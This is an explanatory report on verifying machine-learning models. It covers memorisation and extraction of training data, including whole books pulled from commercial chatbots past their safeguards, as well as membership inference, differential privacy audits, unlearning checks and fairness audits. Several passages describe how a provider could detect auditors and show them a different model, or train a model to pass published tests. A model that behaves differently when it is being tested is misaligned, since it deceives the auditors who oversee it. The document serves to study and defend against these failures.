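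Training reduces a model's error on each record, either by teaching it a general pattern or by storing the record itself in the model. Suppose a web page contains the words "call me on" and a ten-digit phone number. The model can learn to predict the words from thousands of other pages, but none of them helps with the digits. If it hasn't stored the number, it gives each digit a probability of about 10%, which adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the cross-entropy loss per digit and about 23 for the whole number. The model can remove that error only by memorising the number, so unusual records are the most exposed.

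Repetition increases the exposure because each copy pushes the parameters towards the same digits. Training on other pages does little to undo this, just as training on legitimate loan applications did little to weaken the 37-cent backdoor.

Larger models also memorise more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that 1.21% of *The Great Gatsby* could be extracted from the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 2.46% from the version with 13 billion and 20.91% from the version with 70 billion. Tests that look only for exact copies miss near-verbatim ones. For one passage, the probability of an exact copy was practically zero, but the probability of a version within five small edits was 86%.

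### Books recovered from commercial models

The usual extraction test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it reproduces the other 50. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

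Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. The team mainly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily. Famous books also have many copies and quotations online, so these rates are a poor guide to the risk for a letter that someone posted once. The experiments do show that safeguards on a commercial system can fail to stop it from revealing memorised text. An output filter also leaves the text in the model's parameters, and a better attack may extract it.

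### Testing for membership

Some records are easy for any model, so a low loss on a record is weak evidence that the model trained on it. The strongest attacks therefore train many reference models, about half of them with the record and half without it. They then calculate

Λ = p(ℓ | record in the data) / p(ℓ | record not in the data),

where ℓ is the target model's loss on the record. Suppose the loss averages 2.0 in reference models trained with the neighbour's loan record and 2.3 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the bank's model has a loss of 2.05, Λ is about 2.1, which is weak evidence that the neighbour borrowed from the bank.

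In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran this attack on a much larger scale than any earlier study. They trained over 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 50 million pieces of web text, and used 128 reference models in most attacks. When they trained a model on each text only once, with the usual amount of data for its size, the attack's area under the ROC curve stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

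Repetition made the attack more effective. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack scored 0.620 after the model was trained for one pass through its data, and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Texts used late in training were more exposed, as were long texts and texts with many rare words.

Membership inference and extraction were separate risks. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the most extractable of these. A developer who tests only for extraction can therefore miss a membership leak.

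Fine-tuned models are often easier to attack because their datasets are small and developers may train on them several times. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that, on one dataset, identified 19.8% of the records used in training while wrongly flagging 1% of those that weren't. On another dataset, it identified 2.6% while wrongly flagging 0.1%.

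The harm from such an attack depends on the share of candidates who are members. If an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 20 correct accusations and 99 false ones. If half of the candidates are members, about 95% of the accusations are correct. An average score doesn't show this difference, so privacy researchers now ask for results at low false-positive rates.

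### Why many earlier tests were invalid

Several earlier papers reported scores of about 0.8 against large language models. The researchers usually had no list of the training data, so they treated text from before the model's cutoff date as members and newer text as non-members. An attack could then succeed by noticing that a text mentions a recent event, without learning anything from the model. In 2024, Debeshee Das and colleagues demonstrated the flaw by beating the published attacks with simple methods that never used the model. Hayes and colleagues note that membership attacks often barely do better than guessing under controlled conditions.

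In a valid test, researchers choose at random which records go into training, so that the records used and those left out don't differ systematically in any other way. Outsiders can rarely arrange this for a commercial model, and few universities can afford to train thousands of their own. A publicly funded collection of models with published random splits of their data would let many groups test attacks and defences properly.

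### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a limit on what any attack can learn about one record. Let M be a training algorithm that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

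When δ is zero, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. That factor is 2.7 for an ε of 1, 7.4 for 2 and about 22,000 for 10. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the neighbour's record is in the data can become at most 73% sure at an ε of 1, 88% at 2 and 99.995% at 10.

δ allows a small excess over that factor. An algorithm that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ should be far below 1/n.

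The guarantee doesn't stop anyone from drawing conclusions about a person from other people's data. If the bank's model learns that nurses usually repay their loans, the model reveals something about every nurse, including those who never borrowed there.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard private training method, DP-SGD, changes each step of ordinary training. The software draws a random batch and calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for every example in it. It then shortens any gradient that is longer than a limit C:

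g̃ᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. However strange an example is, it can now change the sum of the gradients by at most C. The software adds noise to hide a change of that size, and divides by the batch size B:

g = (1/B) · (Σ g̃ᵢ + σC·z)

Here z is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, one per model parameter, and σ sets the amount of noise. Training then uses g to update the parameters.

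Every training step reduces privacy, so an accounting program tracks the total loss. Under the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. Over 100,000 training steps, that rule would give a total too large to be useful. Modern accounting methods give a much lower total, partly because each example appears in only a few batches and an attacker doesn't know which.

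The noise makes very large batches necessary. Google's VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy, used batches of about 518,000 sequences and a σ of 0.614, which gives the noise in g a total length of about 0.04C. With the same σ and batches of 1,000, the noise would be about 19C long, while the average of the clipped gradients can be at most C long.

### VaultGemma

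Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019).

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
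|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. The largest relative loss is in general knowledge, as expected, because the method limits the influence of each text and many facts appear in only a few texts.

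Google also ran the 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples. It found no memorisation, even counting near copies, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had some. The value of δ is less reassuring, because the 13 trillion training tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, which puts δ close to 1/n instead of far below it. In DP-SGD, though, δ mostly covers rare results whose probability ratio exceeds e^ε by some margin, which is much milder than publishing a whole record.

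By December 2026, no one seems to have released an open model larger than VaultGemma that was trained privately from scratch. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), presented at a conference that June, still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale. Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, and the model may already have memorised personal details during pretraining.

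### One person in many documents

The inequality protects whatever counts as one record, which is called the unit of privacy. OpenDP's *The Local Model* uses a dataset of taxi trips as an example. If the unit is a trip, an attacker can't tell whether someone took a particular trip but may learn roughly how many trips that person took. Hiding whether the person used taxis at all requires a guarantee that covers all of their trips together.

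VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to a single sequence, but a person's data can appear in many. By the simplest bound, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records, and δ grows too. Someone whose phone number appears in ten sequences is protected only at ε = 20, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 485 million, even before counting δ. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and Google counted each copy separately. The actual leak may be far smaller than these bounds, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a large one.

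To guarantee privacy for each person, the developer would have to know which texts concern whom. A bank can group loans by customer number, but text from the web has no such label, and much of the text about a person is written by others. Removing duplicates helps with exact copies, but finding every text about one person without building a surveillance tool is an unsolved problem that public research could take on.

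### Auditing a claimed epsilon

A proof of differential privacy covers the algorithm on paper, and the software may differ from it. An auditor can check by attacking. The auditor trains the model many times with a chosen test record and many times without it, then runs a membership test on each result. If training is private, the share of members caught (TPR) and the share of non-members wrongly flagged (FPR) must satisfy TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

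ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

Suppose δ is zero and the test identifies 20% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Then ε is at least ln(0.20/0.01) = ln 20, or about 3.0, so a developer who claimed an ε of 1 is wrong.

These rates are estimates, so the auditor has to allow for chance. With 1,000 trials of each kind, the same result supports a bound of only about 2.3 at 95% confidence. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that the audit is evidence of a violation if the estimated bound still exceeds the claimed ε. An attack that catches few members can give a higher bound than one that catches many. The fine-tuning attack catches 2.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a bound of ln 26, or about 3.3.

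An audit gives a lower bound on privacy loss because a better attack might reveal more. The proof gives the upper bound, and the true value lies in between if the proof and the code are both correct. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited image classifiers with a theoretical ε of 10. They chose the starting parameters that helped the attacker most and measured ε values of 7.21 and 6.95 on samples of 1,000 records, but 6.48 and 4.96 on the full datasets. The gap between these values and 10 could come from a weak attack or from a proof that overstates the privacy loss.

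Auditing a large language model's privacy by training it repeatedly takes too much compute. An auditor can instead choose many test records, include each one at random in a single training run, and guess which ones went in, but the records can interfere with one another. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) contrasts this method with repeated training, which gives a lower bound on the privacy parameter ε. That bound approaches the true ε if the auditor picks the right pair of datasets and runs enough trials.

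Audits have been most useful for finding faulty software. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) examined a published training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 and found, with 99.9999999% confidence, that the true value was above 2.79. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), auditors who examined a single training step could tell a true ε of 1.57 from a claimed 1.27, though they warn that checking one step misses some bugs. A programmer can easily introduce a fault by clipping the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. The model still trains normally, but the privacy proof no longer applies. JAX-Privacy's developers point out that the components of private training must work closely together, while existing training libraries often keep them separate.

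Researchers have given less attention to auditing models trained on tables, such as the bank's. The NSF grant *Privacy Auditing Frameworks and Defenses for Machine Learning Models* funds Penn State to study these audits, including attacks that infer a missing detail about someone, such as income, from a model's answers.

### NIST's guidelines for judging privacy claims

A buyer learns very little from the claim that a product "uses differential privacy". NIST's Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), is meant to help organisations judge such claims. In the draft, Near and Darais (2023) arranged the conditions for a sound guarantee as a pyramid. The top covers ε and the unit of privacy, the middle covers the algorithm's correctness, usefulness and possible bias, and the bottom covers matters such as security,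 access to the raw data and how the organisation collects it. Each level depends on those beneath it, so a small ε in the model no longer protects anyone if a thief copies the bank's loan records.

According to the draft, an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, while many real systems use values up to 20, and the higher values don't always protect people in practice. VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 is just outside the cautious range, even before accounting for its unit. The draft also warns against comparing two products' ε values when their units or δ values differ.

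The guidelines leave the choice of ε to the organisation. NIST quotes co-author Gary Howarth as saying there is "no simple answer" for balancing privacy with usefulness. Near and Darais wanted the publication to lead to formal standards and then to certification, so that people who can't assess the mathematics could rely on someone else's assessment. For trained models, a certifier would need to check the proof, audit the code and find out how many records one person can have in the training data.

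### Checking that a model has forgotten

When a customer asks the bank to delete a record, erasing it from the database does not remove its effect on the trained model. Retraining without the record does, but takes too much computation to repeat for every request. If the bank has divided its data among many models and combines their outputs by vote, as in the defence against poisoning, it has to retrain only the model that used the record. Machine unlearning takes less computation than full retraining, and adjusts the finished model to resemble one trained without the record.

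Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, applied the differential privacy inequality to this problem, with the retrained model in place of M(D′). They trained image classifiers with a random half of the candidate images, ran a deletion method on that half, and used an attack to guess which images were in it. Methods with a valid proof of deletion gave very low bounds on ε. Continuing to train on the remaining data, a common shortcut, gave a bound of 81.5. The highest bound, 142.5, came from a method whose proof assumes a simple type of loss that neural networks don't have.

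A low result in this audit doesn't prove deletion either. One certified method scored about zero even at settings where its proof allowed an ε of 100,000, so the audit couldn't distinguish strong settings from very weak ones. Results also varied with the data. Deliberately raising the error on the deleted examples gave a bound of 79.5 on images but only 0.17 on Shakespeare's text.

Comparing the adjusted model directly with a retrained one causes false alarms, because two models retrained on the same data can differ just from a change in batch size. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes a test of whether the adjusted model is closer to a retrained model or to the original. Ribero's team tested simplified versions of the approximate methods, and only one passed. The auditor still needs a retrained model, even though unlearning was supposed to avoid the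 expense of retraining. A model can also pass if it is only slightly closer to the retrained model than to the original. Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, notes that the test has not yet been validated on large language models.

For those models, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compared eleven deletion methods in November. None met all four goals: removing the data, keeping the model useful, resisting membership inference and giving the user evidence of deletion. The last two goals conflict because a signal that lets a user confirm the deletion can also reveal to an attacker that the record was once in the training data. The paper proposes training the model to produce a clear signal for auditors and hide it from ordinary users. However, a model trained to pass one check could still retain the data in a form the check doesn't measure.

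All of this is harder if the provider is dishonest. A customer could plant a backdoor in their own data, request deletion and see whether the trigger still works, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can cheat such tests. Cryptographic proofs can confirm that a provider ran a particular deletion procedure on a small model, but not that the procedure works. Deletion can also leak data, because someone who has the model from before and after can sometimes reconstruct the deleted record by comparing the two.

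The most dependable evidence available for a large language model is a signed training record showing that a new version was trained without the data. The customer has to wait for that version, and the record doesn't show whether the same information came in through another page that quotes it.

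## Verifying fairness: definitions, audits and a change in federal policy

A loan model trained on biased decisions can reject creditworthy applicants from one district even if it resists altered inputs and keeps its training records private. The detailed 2020 report in Vanderbilt University's file gives loans and college admissions as examples and calls for training methods that guarantee equitable treatment of all communities.

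The workshop participants grouped fairness with robustness and privacy because researchers need a definition of each before they can measure failures and trace their causes. Average accuracy can't substitute for a definition of fairness. If 2% of applicants come from one district, a model can be wrong about all of them and still be 98% accurate overall.

### Four definitions

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, most of them variants of the four in the table.

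| Definition | What it requires of the bank |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The model approves the same share of applicants from each district |
| Equal error rates | People who would repay have the same chance of approval in each district, and so do people who would default |
| Equal predictive value | The same share of approved applicants repays in each district |
| Similar treatment of similar people | Two applicants with similar finances get similar scores, wherever they live |

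US hiring guidelines from 1978 use the first definition. They generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If one group's rate is 30% and the highest is 40%, the ratio is three-quarters, which is below that threshold.

Cynthia Dwork, who had earlier helped to introduce differential privacy, and colleagues put the fourth definition into mathematical form in 2011:

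|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here f(x) is an applicant's score, d measures how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for a loan, and L sets how strict the rule is. This rule is close to the definition of robustness, so software that proves robustness can in principle prove this kind of fairness too. The difficulty is choosing d. The rule lets the model treat two districts differently only if d counts the applicant's postcode as relevant. Removing the postcode from the data isn't enough to ensure equal treatment, because the model can often infer the postcode from other details, such as the branch where someone applied.

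### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two districts apply to a bank for a loan. In the north, 500 of them would repay it, and in the south 200 would. In each district, the bank wants to approve 80% of the people who would repay, and wants 80% of the people it approves to repay.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would default | 500 | 800 |
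| Good borrowers approved | 400 | 160 |
| All approvals | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 | 40 |
| Share of defaulters approved (false-positive rate) | 20% | 5% |

The bank has achieved equal predictive value and an equal true-positive rate, but a person who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in the north. The selection rates also differ, at 50% and 20%. Better training can't close the gap, because it follows from counting:

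FPR = TPR · (1 − PPV)/PPV · b/(1 − b)

FPR is the false-positive rate, TPR the true-positive rate, PPV the predictive value and b the base rate, the share of the group that would repay. If two groups have different base rates but the same TPR and PPV, their false-positive rates must differ unless the model approves no defaulters. The bank could raise the southern false-positive rate to 20% by approving 160 southern defaulters instead of 40, but then only half of its southern borrowers would repay.

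This conflict caused a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be correct. Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores.

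A verifier therefore needs one definition of fairness, chosen before the test begins. A developer who chooses afterwards can pick whichever definition the model satisfies. The choice depends on whether wrongly refusing or wrongly approving someone does more harm, and on who bears that harm, so it can't be derived from mathematics. The 2020 report partly addressed this by calling for a domain expert on the team to define correct behaviour.

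Some definitions are also harder to check than others. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can calculate selection rates and predictive values from its records but can only estimate error rates. The records may also reflect past unfairness. If southern borrowers defaulted more often because the bank charged them higher interest, the bank partly caused the base rate it measured.

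A model can also treat groups equally on each attribute separately but unfairly on combinations of attributes, a problem that Michael Kearns, who gave the workshop's talk on fairness, studied with colleagues in 2018. Suppose a model approves loans for all men from the north and all women from the south, and nobody else. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for men, for women and for each district, yet two of the four groups never get a loan. An auditor can check combinations, but 20 yes-or-no attributes define about 3.5 billion of them, because each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated combination is computationally hard in the worst case, although practical search methods worked on real data.

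### How NIST measures face recognition

Face recognition avoids the problem of unknown outcomes, because the tester knows who is in each photograph. In December 2019, six months after the workshop, NIST published a study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. One task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests the training data was partly responsible. The rate at which algorithms failed to match two photographs of the same person varied much less between groups.

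These gaps are a security problem as well as a fairness problem, because a false match lets an impostor in. Suppose a passport gate wrongly accepts one impostor in 100,000 from one group and one in 1,000 from another. An impostor from the second group who uses a stolen passport from someone of the same group is a hundred times as likely to get through as an impostor from the first group doing the same.

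NIST has since made the test ongoing. Developers submit new algorithms, and NIST publishes error rates by sex, age and region of birth. In 2022 it also compared ways of summarising the gaps between groups in one number, which can give very different results. If four groups have false-match rates of 1, 2, 2 and 20 per million, dividing the highest rate by the lowest gives 20, while dividing it by the geometric mean of all four gives about 7.

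NIST's method avoids part of the dispute over definitions by reporting both false positives and false negatives for every group and letting the buyer decide which gap is acceptable. The method needs large collections of reliably labeled photographs, which few universities could assemble, so it is a good example of measurement that a public body can do for everyone.

### Audits of language models

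An auditor can easily test a language model that sorts job applications for one kind of unfairness, scoring applicants differently because of their names. The auditor changes only the name on a CV and compares the scores. Because the auditor assigns the names at random, a consistent difference must come from the name.

Jiafu An and colleagues did this in 2025 with about 361,000 CVs and five commercial and open models. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower than comparable white men. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

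Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, also in 2025, made the task more realistic by adding a company description and instructions, for example to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but failed here. In open models, the researchers found and removed the internal signals that represent race and sex, which kept the gaps below 2.5%.

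The two audits found racial gaps in opposite directions, so neither supports a general statement about which group language models favour. An audit applies only to a particular model, prompt and kind of job, so an employer who changes the prompt needs a new audit. The same caution applies to Donald Bowen and colleagues' 2024 study of mortgage decisions. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate, and an instruction to avoid bias almost removed that gap. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that such an instruction might stop working once a lender adds its own details to the prompt.

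Small audits also miss gaps of this size. If an auditor sends 1,000 different applications for each group and the model approves about half, chance alone can easily produce a gap of four percentage points. Using pairs of applications that differ only in the name reduces this noise.

Laws that require audits have had limited success. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish the results of an independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation.

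### Showing the auditor a different model

An audit relies on the company treating the auditor like anyone else. A dishonest bank could keep two models and answer the auditor with the fair one, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test. An auditor is easy to recognise because hundreds of paired applications that differ only in the name form a clear pattern. AI developers already search their traffic for such patterns to catch distillers.

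Asking for past decisions instead of access to the model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bank approved 500 of 1,000 northern applicants and 200 of 1,000 southern ones. It could hand over 200 approvals and 200 refusals from each district, and both would appear to have a 50% approval rate. Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company can choose a sample that looks fair and is hard to distinguish from a representative one.

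Auditors can make cheating harder by spreading their test applications over time and many accounts, or by collecting decisions directly from customers. A stricter method uses cryptography. The bank first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model satisfies the fairness definition without disclosing anything else about the model. The bank also attaches a proof to each loan decision showing that the committed model made it.

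The last step prevents the switch, even if customers check only some of the decisions. If the bank uses a different model for 1% of applicants, checking 300 randomly chosen decisions has a 95% chance of exposing it.

Computing these proofs used to be practical only for very small models. *FairZK*, a 2025 system by Tianyu Zhang and colleagues, proved the fairness of a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, which the researchers estimated was about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. It saves time by calculating an upper limit on unfairness from the parameters and a summary of the data, without running the model on every record. A fair model can fail the check if that limit is too loose.

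Proofs for single decisions take more computation in total because the bank needs a new one each time. *zkLLM*, a 2024 system, took up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output. At that rate, a bank that makes 1,000 decisions a day would need about 11 machines running constantly to produce the proofs. That may be practical for mortgages, but it wouldn't be for a chatbot with millions of users.

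A valid proof of fairness is of little use if the bank records applicants' districts wrongly or proves equal selection rates when the law requires equal error rates. Proofs of robustness have similar limits.

### The change in federal policy

As these methods improved, federal policy changed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact (unequal results for different groups, whether or not anyone intended them). This weakened the legal reason to test for equal selection rates.

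The AI Action Plan, which followed in July, told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its guide to managing AI risks (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, archived by AGORA). That guide, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), lists seven traits of trustworthy AI, the last of which is "fair with their harmful biases managed". Read literally, the instruction does not affect that trait, but it does affect other passages, such as one that asks organisations to prioritise diversity and inclusion in their workforce. In March, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as upcoming work, and its website still offers version 1.0 with a notice that a revision is in progress.

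On the same day as the plan, Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires that models not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and that developers not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

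The administration's main reason is accuracy. The order describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups. The administration argues that developers put preferred outcomes ahead of truth. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but need not buy models with these faults.

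### From the order to contracts

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its testing, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. For sensitive uses, an agency can also ask vendors to disclose the model's standing instructions, bias test results and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

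The guidance is mandatory only for language models. Agencies decide whether to apply it to other AI, so it need not cover the loan models and face-recognition systems for which researchers developed most fairness tests. Under the guidance, each principle's relevance also depends on how the AI is used. For example, truth-seeking will usually matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

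Individual agencies then wrote their own terms. The Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter on the two principles in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, changed its wording several times:

- In March 2026, its first draft named DEI as a dogma that AI systems may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026).
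- In June, a second draft removed the words "make commercial efforts to", so that contractors simply had to ensure compliance, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains.
- The version in force since 19 October drops most mentions of the principles and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately.

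Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government kept the right to test models automatically for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. A formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so the wording may change again.

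The Defense Department has stayed closer to the order. A 20 October memo states that compliance with both principles is mandatory and provides model contract language that each part of the department can adapt to the risk of the purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Research grants also changed. In 2019 the National Science Foundation and Amazon started a programme on fairness in AI, to which each planned to contribute up to $10 million. In April 2025 the foundation announced it was ending awards that did not match its priorities, including some on DEI and misinformation. That June, a federal judge ordered it and two other agencies to restore cancelled grants to University of California researchers while their lawsuit continued. Reviewers could disagree about whether a study of unequal error rates in face recognition is measurement science or DEI, so researchers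 have a reason to avoid the subject even where no rule forbids it.

### What the critics say

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued in August 2025 that the order would discourage developers from reducing bias in their models and so make them less accurate. Contractors had more practical objections. A trade coalition told GSA that companies which only resell or operate a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Others complained that the principles were too vague, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The October wording suggests that these complaints had some effect.

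The administration and its critics disagree less about testing than their language suggests. The order's definition of DEI includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex, so an audit that swaps the names on CVs serves both sides. Using much the same method, Karvonen and Marks found the sort of bias that the order condemns, and An and colleagues found some that its critics worry about. The two sides mainly disagree about equal selection rates and about training a model to produce them. Critics see such training as a remedy for biased data, while the administration sees it as putting a preferred outcome ahead of accuracy.

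Critics could also argue that the order itself isn't neutral, since DEI is the only dogma it names. Vought's guidance repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI", which makes the principle easier to turn into a test that treats both political sides alike.

### Neutrality as a measurable property

Vought suggests one such test, which uses pairs of prompts on political subjects. The tester might ask for a speech in favour of a gun law and then for a speech against it, and compare the responses for quality, length and willingness to help. This applies Dwork's definition to requests instead of people, so similar requests should get similar treatment whichever side they favour. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, in which a language model graded the answers.

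Suppose a model refuses 12 of 600 requests from one side and 30 of the matching 600 from the other, and never refuses both requests in a pair. A difference that large would occur by chance in only about 1 in 100 tests. Refusals are easy to count, but judging whether one speech is more persuasive than another requires a grader, who may also have political leanings. Using graders from both sides and publishing how often they disagree would show how far to trust the scores.

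Equal treatment can also conflict with truth-seeking. If two parties each claim that their tax plan raised revenue, and the evidence supports only one, a truthful model has to treat the claims differently. Tests of neutrality therefore work best for requests without a factual answer, such as writing a speech or summarizing arguments, and factual questions need a separate test of accuracy.

CAISI has run a factual test on Chinese models, as the Action Plan requested. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. The testers had a list of specific claims that they could check against evidence. For disputes within the United States, people often disagree about which claims belong on such a list.

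A usable federal standard would have to specify the prompts, the graders and the largest acceptable gap. It would also have to require testing the model with the agency's own instructions in place, since those can change its answers. Some prompts would have to stay unpublished, because a developer can train a model to be even-handed on the published ones. NIST's face-recognition tests already use photographs that the developers never see.

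## Where security, privacy, fairness and accuracy conflict

Making a model more robust, private or fair often makes it worse in another way. The detailed 2020 report in Vanderbilt University's file therefore called for "pairwise (or more) comparisons" of performance, security, robustness and fairness. Researchers have since compared most of these pairs, but mainly on small image classifiers and tables of personal data. There is much less evidence on large language models.

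### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training uses attacked inputs to teach a model to ignore faint patterns that an attacker can easily change. Many of these patterns also help the model classify ordinary inputs, so ignoring them reduces accuracy. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. The table shows their results, along with how often they correctly guessed whether an image was in the training data. They tested each robust model against attacks of the size it had trained on, and the ordinary model against attacks of size 8/255.

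| Largest change in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| 2/255 | 93.7% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4/255 | 91.2% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

The loss of nearly eight points at 8/255 is now out of date. RobustBench's best model for that limit, trained on a huge number of synthetic images, withstands far more attacks than the 2019 model did. It is only about one point less accurate on unaltered images than the leaderboard's ordinary model, though the best ordinary networks are more accurate than both.

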